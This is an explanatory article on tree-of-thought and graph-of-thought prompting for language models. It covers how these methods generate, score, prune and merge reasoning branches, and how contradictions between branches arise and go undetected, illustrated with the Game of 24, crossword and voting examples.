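# Tree-of-thought and graph-of-thought prompting, and contradictions between reasoning branches

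## Chains, trees and graphs of reasoning

Tree-of-thought and graph-of-thought prompting are methods for getting a large language model to explore several lines of reasoning on a problem at once. A separate controlling program prompts the model for several possible next steps, gets a score for each, and continues from the better ones. Lines of reasoning can only split in the tree version, but in the graph version they can also rejoin, so that one piece of text draws on several earlier ones. Both methods date from 2023, and they change only what the program sends to the model and what it does with the replies, not the model itself.

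Lines of reasoning about the same problem sometimes contradict each other. A program that picks one line discards the contradiction along with the other lines, while a program that combines lines may carry the contradiction into its answer. Neither method, as first published, calls for listing the claims in each line.

### From a direct answer to a vote

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. To write, the model starts from a text called the prompt, picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats. If it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same prompt should give the same output each time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling), the output can differ from run to run. Either way, the model writes from left to right and cannot delete a token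 once it has added it.

The simplest way to use a language model is to put a question in the prompt, perhaps with a few solved examples, and take the reply as the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the examples, adding the working to each one. In one of their questions, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 after an example with a bare answer, but after an example with the steps written out, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The steps a model writes out before its answer are called a chain of thought. With eight such examples in the prompt, the largest GPT and PaLM models (from OpenAI and Google) more than doubled their score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Later work made the examples optional. According to *A Survey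 of Large Language Models* (2023), a simple instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can produce the same behaviour.

Wei and colleagues tested why writing out the steps helps by trying two substitutes. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which added tokens without the content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as no reasoning, so the gain seems to come from the content of the steps and from writing them before the answer. This dependence on earlier steps is also the weakness of a chain, because an early error carries into every later step. Of 50 chains the team read that had ended in a wrong answer, 46% were nearly right, with only a minor fault such as a calculator error or one missing step.

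One remedy is to run the model many times and return the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) did this with 40 independently sampled chains per question in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. In their example, a question about a woman who sells her spare eggs, two of three chains reach $18 by different routes and the third makes a mistake, so the method returns $18. The method assumes that correct chains tend to reach the same answer while wrong ones scatter, so it fails when most chains share one mistake. It raised PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%, but its score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, only from 79.0% to 80.7%.

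Self-consistency is a crude way to resolve disagreement between chains, because it counts their final answers and discards the reasoning that led to them. It also needs answers that can match exactly, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Essays would each get one vote, so none would win. Wang and colleagues suggested that the method could extend to open-ended text if someone had a good measure of whether two answers "agree or contradict each other".

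### Letting reasoning split, and then rejoin

Chains in a vote are generated separately, so one that goes wrong at its first step still runs to its conclusion, and the other chains can't use any good steps in it. In May 2023 two groups independently proposed branching within the reasoning. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had the model produce several candidate next steps from each partial solution, score them, and continue from the promising ones. They tested this on arithmetic puzzles, crosswords and short pieces of writing. In *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*, Long (2023) built a Sudoku solver in which a controller sends the model back to an earlier position when it gets stuck or breaks a rule. Long's design allows an ordinary program, rather than the model, to check partial solutions wherever the problem has clear rules, as Sudoku does.

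Each step in these schemes is called a thought, and its size depends on the task. In a number puzzle a thought is a line of arithmetic, and in a writing task it may be a plan for a whole passage. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, a survey by Besta, Memedi and colleagues (2024), defines a thought as a "semantic unit of task resolution", meaning a step in solving the task, whatever form it takes. A branch is one line of thoughts among several that start from the same problem or partial solution. Pruning is dropping a branch, and everything that would have followed from it, because of a low score.

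Yao and colleagues acknowledge that none of this was new as an account of problem solving. They trace their method to work that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in the 1950s, when they wrote some of the first programs to prove theorems in logic. *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's review of the theory as it stood in 1970, describes a solver moving through a "problem space". Each point is a state of knowledge, and at every turn the solver chooses which point to continue from and what to do there. Their example is the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Trying them all at five a minute would take over a month, yet many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes, because they start with the column that leaves the fewest possibilities open and work outwards.

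In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon explained why such shortcuts matter. If every position leads to B others, a tree D steps deep has B to the power D end points, which soon becomes too many for any computer to search. Good solvers therefore search selectively. Chess programs of the time examined up to a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred. Yao and colleagues added a new way to choose branches. Earlier programs judged which branches looked promising by using hand-written rules, as the chess computer Deep Blue did, or through training, as the Go program AlphaGo did. In tree of thoughts, the language model judges each partial solution by reasoning about it in words.

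In the older theory, a solver uses contradictions to decide which branches to abandon. A person working on DONALD + GERALD by trial and error tries a digit, finds that it makes some column impossible, and backs up. Here the branch contradicts the rules of the puzzle. Two branches can also contradict each other even though each looks sound alone, and this problem becomes pressing once branches can merge.

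In August 2023, Besta, Blach and colleagues (2023) introduced merging in *Graph of Thoughts*. They argued that a tree is too rigid, because a person with a hard problem may abandon one idea, start on another, and then notice that part of the first would improve the second. They drew reasoning as a graph, with a point for each thought and an arrow from one thought to another wherever the model used the first as direct input for the second. A merged thought has several incoming arrows, whereas a thought in a tree has at most one. Their main example is sorting a long list of digits, which the models of the day got wrong beyond a certain length. The program cuts the list into pieces, has the model sort each piece, and then has it merge the sorted pieces.

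### Rival branches and part branches

Rival branches are different answers to the same question. If two friends each work out the quickest way to the station, one might choose the bridge while the other, believing it is shut, chooses the ring road. The driver will follow at most one of these plans. Part branches each settle a piece of a problem. If the same friends plan a holiday, one might buy the flights while the other finds a hotel, and the trip needs both.

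Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey of ways to spend extra computation on an answer, find the same divide among tree-shaped methods. In the more common type, the children of a point are "competing solutions", and one path from root to tip makes the answer. In the other type, the answer needs every tip. Tree of Clarifications, a method for ambiguous questions, works this way. It lists the possible meanings of a question, answers each one and combines the answers. AI researchers have long used the term and–or tree for a structure that mixes the two types, in which some subproblems are alternatives and others have to be solved together. The same distinction applies to methods that are not trees. The forty chains in a self-consistency vote are competing attempts at the whole answer, whereas each piece of the list in the sorting task supplies part of it.

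Branches contradict each other when their claims cannot all be true of the same problem. This is normal for rival branches, since sampling many chains would be pointless if they never differed. The disagreement ends when the program chooses one branch, though the choice may be wrong. For example, if a driver picks a plan that crosses a bridge and rejects one that warns the bridge may be closed, the warning is lost and the driver still doesn't know whether the bridge is open. But the chosen plan doesn't contradict itself about the bridge.

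When each branch solves part of the problem, a contradiction cannot be resolved by discarding one of them, because the answer needs both. If the flight lands on the 4th and the hotel booking starts on the 3rd, both dates go into the plan. Scoring branches one at a time does not help much either, since each booking is fine on its own and the conflict is visible only when the two are compared. Yang and colleagues list "inconsistent or incompatible conclusions" among the main worries about methods that run several paths in parallel and combine them at the end.

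The sorting task does not have this problem because the sorted pieces of a list make no claims about each other. The model can miscount while merging them, but the pieces cannot contradict each other. Contradictions can arise between parts of a plan, a legal argument or a research summary, because the claims in one part bear on those in another.

A branch can also change type. If a model combines elements of two rival plans into a third, as graph of thoughts permits, the rivals become parts of the new plan, which can then contain conflicting beliefs from both. It might route the driver over the bridge and, two sentences later, allow extra time because the bridge is shut.

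### Two meanings of "state"

All of these schemes keep track of something they call a state, which is simpler than the word can suggest. Yao and colleagues write a state as s = [x, z₁…zᵢ], where x is the problem and z₁…zᵢ are the thoughts so far. In the Game of 24, for example, the player must make 24 from four given numbers. If the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, the state after one step is those numbers plus a line such as "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10)". The model rereads this text before writing the next line. Long's system has a memory that can store the whole conversation with the model and the history of the search. Graph of thoughts has a "Graph Reasoning State", which records the operations completed so far and every thought, with its score and whether it passed a validity check.

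In the sense that matters for contradictions, an explicit state is a structured record, kept outside the running text, of what has been claimed, on what grounds, and which claims conflict. For the holiday, it would have an entry for the arrival date with two values, the 4th from the ticket and the 3rd from the hotel reservation, marked as conflicting. A state in the first sense would contain the same information in the two friends' full messages, but whoever writes the final plan would have to notice the conflict while reading.

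Some of these systems keep part of an explicit state. In Long's Sudoku solver, each filled cell is a claim, and a program can detect two sevens in the same row without using the model. But the board belongs to a single branch and doesn't record the reason for an entry. The arrows in graph of thoughts do record sources, but only between whole thoughts. If a merged paragraph draws on two earlier ones, the graph records that link but not which sentence came from which paragraph. The 1970 theory was in one respect closer to an explicit state than its descendants are. In Simon and Newell's account, the solver's state of knowledge after the first step of DONALD + GERALD is a short list of facts: D is 5, T is 0, and there is a 1 to carry.

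Sources use the term "explicit state representation" differently. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats problem solving as controlling a process, also applies the term to chains and trees of thought, because their text is at least visible, unlike the model's internal computation. But it also describes this text as weakly typed, meaning that nothing marks one passage as an assumption and another as a result, and as lacking any record of which statements depend on which, so the difference is mostly about the label.

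### Branching without being asked

In 2023, an outside program had to make a model branch. By 2026, reasoning models do much of this unprompted. They are trained to write long reasoning, including their own attempts and corrections, before answering, and they try an approach, drop it and start another within one continuous text. Cai and colleagues see a serious possibility that such training could make outside control largely optional. They leave open whether a model that checks its own work stays reliable on problems unlike those it trained on, and whether anyone could verify that it does.

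Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. They used another model to turn 9,696 pieces of reasoning from 14 of the players into trees of the moves each had considered. Models with bigger trees won more often. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, played at two settings of reasoning effort, and it built larger trees and won more games at the higher setting. The number of first moves a model considered predicted winning, but once the researchers allowed for that number, looking further ahead did not.

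They then asked which parts of a tree the chosen move depended on. For every model they fitted, a formula that scored each candidate move by the position right after it, ignoring every reply the model had written down, predicted the choices better than a formula using the whole tree. Where the two formulas disagreed, only the first was right on 1,236 turns and only the second on 512. They also removed paragraphs from the reasoning to see which ones changed the move, and the results were consistent with this. This is one small game, and the models tested, including DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the strongest of late 2026. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a branch shaped an answer just because it appears in the text before it.

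## Generating, scoring and pruning branches

In tree of thoughts, an ordinary program runs the search and stores each branch as a separate piece of text, so researchers can read the branches directly. When a reasoning model branches inside its own text, researchers have to reconstruct the tree afterwards. The evaluator is whatever scores the branches, which can be a prompt, a second model or a piece of code.

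*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) restates the method in the terms of older search programs and points out that the model keeps no memory between calls. Each prompt must therefore contain everything the model needs to know about the branch it is extending or scoring, so the program's description of a branch limits what the model can notice about it.

### Four choices

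According to Yao and colleagues, anyone who builds a tree of thoughts has to decide how big each thought is, how the model generates candidates, how it scores them, and in what order the program explores them.

A thought should be small enough for the model to write several good and different versions of it, and large enough for the evaluator to tell whether it helps. A whole book is too big and a single token is too small. In the crossword task from the original Tree of Thoughts paper, for example, a thought was the word for one clue. Thoughts in one tree can differ in size. The full version of *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* describes a system that lets a single thought be anything from one step to the entire rest of the solution. Two branches with the same number of thoughts may then be at very different distances from an answer.

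The program can generate candidates by sending the same prompt k times and sampling a reply each time. This suits thoughts such as plans, which can vary so much that two samples rarely match. Alternatively, it can ask for several candidates in one reply. This suits a crossword word or a line of arithmetic, where separate samples would often repeat each other, because the model generates each candidate with the earlier ones in its context. Sharon warns that such lists tend to cluster around a few likely ideas. The program can also filter the candidates, for example by rejecting a move the rules forbid in the current position.

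The evaluator can score one state at a time with a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". Yao and colleagues prompt it to try a few quick continuations and to use common sense. For instance, 5, 5 and 14 can make 24 by simple addition, while 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach it. When no such scale exists, as with the coherence of a plan, the evaluator can instead compare several states and vote for the most promising. The program can repeat either prompt and add up the replies, which takes more model calls but gives steadier scores.

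The method puts two branches in the same prompt only when the model votes, and even then the model's task is to pick the better branch, not to find where they disagree.

### The two search procedures

Yao and colleagues used two search orders, one of which was breadth-first search. It extends all its branches together, one thought at a time, and has three settings: k, the number of candidates per state; b, the number of states kept after each round; and T, the number of rounds.

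1. Start with a set that contains only the problem.
2. For every state in the set, get k candidate thoughts and add each one to the end of that state. This gives up to b × k longer states.
3. Score all of them.
4. Keep the b states with the highest scores and drop the rest.
5. After T rounds of steps 2 to 4, have the model write the final answer from the best remaining state.

Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it will go before trying another. It uses k and T as before, but replaces b with a threshold score.

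1. If the current state already contains T thoughts, have the model write an answer from it and record that answer.
2. Otherwise, get k candidates and sort them with the most promising first.
3. Score the state that the first candidate leads to. If the score is no higher than the threshold, prune that candidate and move to the next.
4. If the score is higher, go back to step 1 with the longer state.
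5. When a state has no candidates left, return to the state before it and take the next candidate there.

Pruning keeps the number of states to score manageable in the breadth-first version. With k = 10 and T = 3, a tree without pruning has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 states to score, but one with b = 5 has 10 + 50 + 50 = 110. However, the search permanently discards any state ranked below fifth in its round, even a good one. A threshold compares each state's score with a fixed cutoff, so it can keep many good states or none. It doesn't limit the number of states to score, and it prunes nothing if the evaluator scores every state above the cutoff.

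### A worked game

In the Game of 24, the player must use each of four numbers exactly once and can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Each line of working takes two of the numbers and replaces them with the result. Counting the order of the two numbers, there are 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 ways to write the first line, 24 ways to write the second and 8 to write the third. A conventional program can run through all 9,216 combinations in an instant. The game is an interesting test of language models because a model has to choose well among these combinations.

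With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, the model might propose five first lines, and the evaluator might label them as a sensible player would.

| Proposed line | Numbers left | Quick trial | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 | sure |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | (13 − 9) × 6 = 24 | sure |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | 23 + 9 − 4 = 28 and 23 + 4 − 9 = 18 | maybe |
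| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | 10 + 13 + 13 = 36 and 10 + 13 − 13 = 10 | impossible |
| 9 × 13 = 117 | 4, 10, 117 | far too big | impossible |

The program turns the labels into numbers, for example 2 for "sure", 1 for "maybe" and 0 for "impossible". In the original experiment it asked the model for each label three times, so three replies of "sure" add up to 6 and three of "maybe" to 3. "Maybe" is too high a rating for 4, 9 and 23, since no combination of them makes 24, but a few quick trials don't prove that.

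If the program keeps two states, it drops the last three lines and prompts the model to continue the first two. From 4, 4, 10 the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6, and 4 + 4 = 8, leaving 8 and 10. The evaluator marks the first as sure and the second as impossible, because 8 and 10 make only 18, 2, 80 or a fraction. In the third round the model proposes 4 × 6 = 24. It must then combine the three lines into one expression, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

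With b = 5, as in the original experiment, the program would have kept all five first lines, including the two that the evaluator had marked as impossible, because the algorithm keeps the best b states however bad they are. Yao and colleagues note that a more efficient version could drop states marked impossible and stop as soon as it finds a solution.

The search can also do the same work twice. From 6, 9, 13 the model would probably propose 13 − 9 = 4, which again leaves 4 and 6. The two branches have made the same two subtractions in opposite orders, but an algorithm that treats each sequence of lines as a separate state carries both forward. Sharon lists detecting such duplicates reliably as an open problem for states made of text, though in this game a program could do it by sorting and comparing the remaining numbers.

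With b = 5 and three rounds, the program sends 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 prompts for proposals. If each returns ten lines, there are 110 candidates, and scoring each three times takes 330 replies, for a total of 341 per game before the final expression. Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm of Thoughts*, measured 109.1 calls per game when running the method. The example would come to 121 calls, close to that figure, if one call returned all three scores for a candidate. Simplified diagrams can hide how many calls the method needs. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) illustrates the game with three proposals per prompt, but notes that the original asks for more proposals and scores each chain of thoughts several times.

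### What GPT-4 gained in 2023

Yao and colleagues ran their experiments between 5 and 16 May 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They used 100 games from a website that ranks 1,362 games by how long people take to solve them. According to a dataset card on Hugging Face, people solve 80 to 90% of games of this difficulty, taking 10 to 15 seconds each.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
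| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, then up to 10 rounds of correction | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% |
| Tree of thoughts, b = 1 | 45% |
| Tree of thoughts, b = 5 | 74% |

In the best-of-100 rows, a game counts as solved if any of the 100 attempts is right. This is reasonable for this game because a program can check an answer by doing the arithmetic. In the correction row, the model received feedback from the program whenever its answer was wrong.

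Chains of thought did badly because the first line matters so much. About 60% of them had already failed after one line, meaning that no continuation could reach 24. A typical first line begins "4 + 9", which for the numbers above leaves 10, 13 and 13, and these cannot make 24. A model that writes from left to right is committed to that step once it has written two numbers and an operator.

Like a chain, the tree with b = 1 follows a single line of working and never goes back, yet it solved 45% of the games. The difference is that the model lists several possible lines and the evaluator scores them before the program keeps one. This seems to account for most of the improvement, and keeping five states instead of one adds another 29 percentage points.

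The tree used about 5,500 output tokens per game, compared with 6,700 for 100 chains, and cost $0.74 per game at the prices of the time. Sel and colleagues later got 71% from GPT-4, compared with 69% for the tree, by showing it worked examples of a search and having it do the whole search in a single call. Trees added little on tasks that GPT-4 already did well. Yao and colleagues tried 100 questions from each of two standard sets. On GSM8K, the tree got 90 right and a chain got 86. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the tree got 83 and the chain got 82.

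To find out whether generating or scoring was the harder part, Yao and colleagues (2023) replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role at a time. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, success on the Game of 24 fell from 74% to 64%. With GPT-3.5 as the generator it fell to 31%, and with GPT-3.5 in both roles to 19%. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with open models. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the generator, the tree solved 33.4% of the games when the evaluator had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 33.8% when it had 70 billion. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the generator, no evaluator got the tree above 2%, which was worse than asking that model for a direct answer.

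They concluded that the generator matters more than the evaluator and that a small evaluator will do. But in their own tests, the 70-billion-parameter generator solved only 10.8% of the games with a 2-billion-parameter evaluator, about the same as the 10.4% it solved with a plain chain. A sufficiently poor evaluator can therefore cancel the whole benefit of the tree. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, that more search can even lower accuracy when evaluators are weak.

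### Crosswords, and what the evaluator got wrong

A solution to the Game of 24 takes only three thoughts. To test a longer search, Yao and colleagues used crosswords in which five words across and five words down fill a five-by-five grid. A solution takes up to ten thoughts, one for each word, so they used depth-first search with a limit of 100 steps per puzzle.

Before each prompt, the program turns the words filled in so far into letter patterns for the remaining clues. If the first row is "tasks" and the second is "motor", the first column has to begin with t and m, so the clue "To heap" gets the pattern "tm___". The model proposes words for the open clues and gives a confidence level for each. The program repeats this prompt five times and combines the replies into a ranked list. The evaluator then judges, for each remaining clue, whether any word could still fit. If it rates even one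 clue "impossible", the program drops the state and backtracks.

In this example it would be right to do so, because no English word for "to heap" begins with tm. "Tasks" and "motor" may each look like a good answer to its own clue, but they cannot both be in the grid. The search can detect this contradiction because both words put letters into the same pattern.

| Method | Letters right | Words right | Puzzles solved |
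|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree, picking the best state it visited | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Tree without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

There were only 20 puzzles, so each is worth five percentage points, and the tree solved four. The fourth row shows the result when the best board the search visited is picked using knowledge of the solution. That raises the total to seven, so in three cases the program had reached the right board but submitted another. Its rule was to submit the board with the most thoughts, or the first of these if several tied.

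Without backtracking, the program kept filling in the most promising word for up to 20 steps and could overwrite earlier ones. The share of correct words fell from 60% to 20%, which is strong evidence that backtracking helped.

Without pruning, the tree did worse overall and submitted only one correct board. But its search reached the correct board in four puzzles, three of which the tree with pruning could not solve within 100 steps. One cause was that GPT-4, as the evaluator, did not recognize some of the rare and obsolete words in these small crosswords, and sometimes declared a clue impossible when the right answer was already in the grid. In one case it took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda".

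The search drops a state if the evaluator judges any remaining clue "impossible", so one mistake can remove a correct state. Suppose that the evaluator wrongly rejects 5% of the clues that can be filled, and that its mistakes are independent. A correct state with eight clues left then survives with probability 0.95 to the power 8, or about 66%. Asking several times would help if the mistakes were random, but not if the model doesn't know a word, since it will probably reject that word every time.

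A wrong "maybe" does less harm than a wrong "impossible", because it only wastes the calls that the program makes on a dead end. An evaluator for this kind of search should therefore label a state "impossible" only with good reason. *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023) adds an estimate of the score's uncertainty to depth-first search, and the program explores a state only if its score is high enough and its uncertainty low enough. This extra condition can only remove more states, so the program would still prune "agend" if its score stayed the same.

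### The writing task

For the third task, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 four random sentences and asked for a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of the sentences. The tree has only one intermediate thought, the plan. The model writes five plans and votes five times on which is most promising, and the program keeps the winner. The model then writes five passages from that plan and votes five times again, and the program selects one passage without combining any.

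Across 100 sets of sentences, the tree's passages averaged 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 6.93 for a chain of thought that planned and then wrote, and 6.19 for a direct answer. GPT-4 gave these scores, and it had also written the passages and done the voting. Some of the paper's authors also compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them. They had a real but mild preference for the tree, choosing its passage in 41 pairs and the chain's in 21, and finding the other 38 about equally coherent.

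A simpler method scored slightly higher than the tree. When GPT-4 wrote a direct answer, then reread and revised it up to five times, the score rose from 6.19 to 7.67. Revising the tree's own passage took it to 7.91. Sharon plausibly suggests that this is because a model revising a full draft can see the whole text, while a tree has to commit to a partial one, here a plan, before anyone knows how the passage will turn out. Small changes are unlikely to fix a fundamentally bad draft, but seeing the whole text presumably matters more for coherence.

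### The puzzles come with a state, and the writing task does not

In the first two tasks, each branch has a short, exact record of its current state. In the Game of 24, this is the list of remaining numbers. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023), which trains neural networks to guide a search through the same game, defines the state as just those numbers. They alone determine whether a branch can still reach 24. In Yao and colleagues' version, the program extracts the remaining numbers at every step and puts them in the next prompt, so the model doesn't have to work out which numbers it has already used. In the crossword, the record is the letters already in the grid, which the program restates as a pattern for each open clue.

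These records meet much of the definition of an explicit state, because each is structured and a program can store it separately from the running text and check it. In the crossword, the program doesn't allow a new word to change a letter already in the grid, so two words in one branch can never require different letters in the same square. The records leave out the reasons for a claim, such as why the model chose "motor" over another word, but a puzzle solver that can always backtrack has little need for them.

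The rules of an arithmetic game determine which numbers remain, and the rules of a crossword determine which letters two words share, so nobody had to design a record of either. The experiments therefore cannot show how well a tree of thoughts works on such tasks without this record. Nor do they show that the record explains the tree's success. The worked examples in the chain-of-thought prompt also listed the numbers left after each line, and those chains solved only 4% of the games. Yao and colleagues did not test the tree without the list, so the list's contribution to the tree's 74% success rate is unknown.

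Planning problems fall in between, with a compact state that the text only implies. In Sharon's example, block A is on block B, block B is on block C, and the goal is to get C onto B. A branch might contain the moves "A to the table" and "B onto A", which determine where every block is without listing the positions. If the model then proposes moving A onto C, it has overlooked that B is on A. To catch this, an evaluator must replay the moves, either in the model's own working or in a simulator that tracks the blocks. With a simulator, the program can discard the illegal move before it enters the tree.

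For the writing task, the state is the plan followed by the passage. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a guide that builds the method in code, stores the state as a single string and adds each new thought after a line break. One of its examples, a passage that GPT-4 wrote as an ordinary chain, suggests what kind of inconsistency can go unnoticed. Its hero, John, is an astronaut who wants to discourage women from approaching him. The third paragraph must end with a sentence about a woman who uses sign language to put off men, so John remembers a deaf friend, and the sentence appears to be about her. In the next paragraph, the women John turned down remember a man who "suddenly became mute", so the passage attributes the trick first to the friend and then to John.

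Perhaps both of them used sign language, so this is not quite a contradiction. But the string has no separate entry for who used it, whereas the crossword has an entry for every square, so a program can't check the string in the same way. An evaluator could notice the confusion only by reading closely, and the vote prompt only asks it to analyse the passages and pick the most promising. The vote can therefore choose a passage that has this kind of problem within it.

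### Steering what the branches say

In the original method, the program selects which branches survive but has little control over how they differ. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, varies a branch's wording more easily than its substance. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) gives the program more control through a menu of actions fixed in advance, such as a topic to develop or a form of argument to use. At each state, a prompt called the controller picks n different actions from the menu. The generator writes one thought for each action, the evaluator scores the thoughts, and the program keeps the best k.

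The program makes the generator follow an action by writing the opening words of the thought. In the paper's example, the task is to argue for a ban on single-use plastics. The controller picks the topic "success of existing bans" and the structure "exemplification", the program starts the thought with "For example", and the model continues with California's ban. The menu of actions also includes finishing, so a branch can stop when its reasoning is sufficient instead of running to a fixed depth.

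STATe-of-Thoughts was compared with other methods on NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's replies to the same prompt differ in substance. Each method wrote eight replies to each creative-writing prompt. At a temperature of 0.7, an ordinary tree gave 2.27 distinct replies on average, independent chains of thought gave 2.59, chains with the menu of actions in their prompt gave 3.33, and STATe-of-Thoughts gave 4.57. STATe-of-Thoughts also scored higher for quality than the tree, at 3.52 against 1.99. The trees in this test were only one thought deep, so the results reflect how branches begin and exclude anything a longer search would add.

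Each branch also ends up with a log of its actions, which Bamberger and colleagues use to find out which sequences of actions go with persuasive arguments. The log is a structured record kept outside the running text, but it leaves out the claims a branch makes. It would show that a branch argued by example from existing bans, but not what the branch said about California. The logs could therefore show the same action for two branches that make opposite claims about the same law.

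### What the older theory of search adds

Sharon's restatement is useful mainly for identifying guarantees that tree of thoughts lacks. Classical search programs rank a state by f = g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the state and h estimates the remaining cost. In the block example, Sharon compares two of the legal moves that could follow "A to the table" and "B onto A". Moving C onto B reaches the goal in 3 moves, so g is 3, h is 0 and f is 3. Moving B to the table leaves an estimated one move to go, so f is 3 + 1 = 4. The program chooses the state with the lower f. If h is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost, a classical algorithm such as A* is certain to find a lowest-cost solution.

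In tree of thoughts, g is often zero because thoughts have no agreed cost, and h tends to be a rating of how promising a state looks, where higher is better. Adding such a rating to a cost would be meaningless. If the rating is a probability of success, taking its negative logarithm gives something like a cost, with 0.9 becoming 0.11 and 0.5 becoming 0.69. A vote can't be converted because it only ranks the states in one prompt against each other and gives no score to compare with states elsewhere in the tree.

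Sharon compared twelve uses of these methods, from arithmetic puzzles to programming, and found none that computed h from an explicit model of the task. Every score came from a language model or some other learned estimate, even where a program could verify the final answer. The Game of 24 does not need a learned estimate. Three remaining numbers leave only 24 × 8 = 192 ways to continue, so a few lines of code could label every state correctly. Such an evaluator would never drop a branch that could still succeed. Chen, Wang and colleagues used code to find all the solutions so they could simulate evaluators of any accuracy.

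No such program exists for the writing task, because nobody can compute whether a plan will lead to a coherent passage. Sharon calls pruning in this task "unsound", meaning that it discards branches because they rank lower than others, not because they are invalid. A good plan may lose the vote, and the winning plan may contain a mistake that the model was not asked to look for in any of the five votes.

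## Merging branches into one answer

A program can merge several branches into one answer in three ways. It can vote on the final answers, as self-consistency does. It can score the branches and select the best one. Or it can synthesise a new answer by having a model read several branches and write one from them.

Suppose the question is what a school trip costs. Twenty pupils pay £12 each, their teacher pays £20, and the group gets 10% off. Two chains leave out the teacher and give £216. A third includes the teacher but leaves out the discount and gives £260. A vote returns £216. Selection returns £216 or £260, depending on the scorer. A model that reads all three chains could combine the teacher's fare from the third with the discount from the other two and return £234, the correct answer.

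Voting needs answers that match exactly, and it keeps only the most common one. Selection works on any kind of answer but needs a scorer that can recognise a good branch. It throws away the other branches, including any good steps in them. Synthesis needs a model that can read all the branches at once and work out which parts to trust. It doesn't have to throw anything away, but its output usually doesn't show which branch a claim came from or what the model left out.

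### Why a vote can help or hurt

Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model gives the right one with probability p, and the program samples five independent chains. The right answer wins if at least three chains reach it, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where the 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or which four chains are right. With p = 0.6 the terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right about 68% of the time. With p = 0.4 it is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single chain.

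Majority voting favours whichever answer a single chain is more likely to give. If five independent chains choose between two answers, and each is right with probability p = 0.6, a 3–2 split for the right answer is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as a 3–2 split against it. A 4–1 split is 1.5³ or about 3.4 times as likely, and a unanimous vote about 7.6 times. With p = 0.4, the same ratios favour the wrong answer. More chains strengthen the effect in both directions. With 101 chains, the vote is right about 98% of the time when p = 0.6 and 2% when p = 0.4.

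If there are more than two possible answers, voting can favor the right one even when the model gives it less than half the time, as long as it is the most likely answer. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, a vote over five chains, with ties broken at random, is right about 60% of the time. If the model instead gave the same wrong answer every time it was wrong, the vote would be right about 32% of the time. Sampling the chains separately doesn't prevent such shared errors, because a misunderstanding built into the model affects all of them.

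How much voting helps can vary between mathematics contests. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, sampled 128 solutions per problem from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and took majority votes over sets of eight. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong school students, a single solution was right 50.9% of the time and a vote 67.9%. On the harder 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT), a single solution was right 22.8% of the time and a vote only 26.7%. At least one solution was right in 44.3% of the HMMT sets, so voting often missed a right answer that was in the set.

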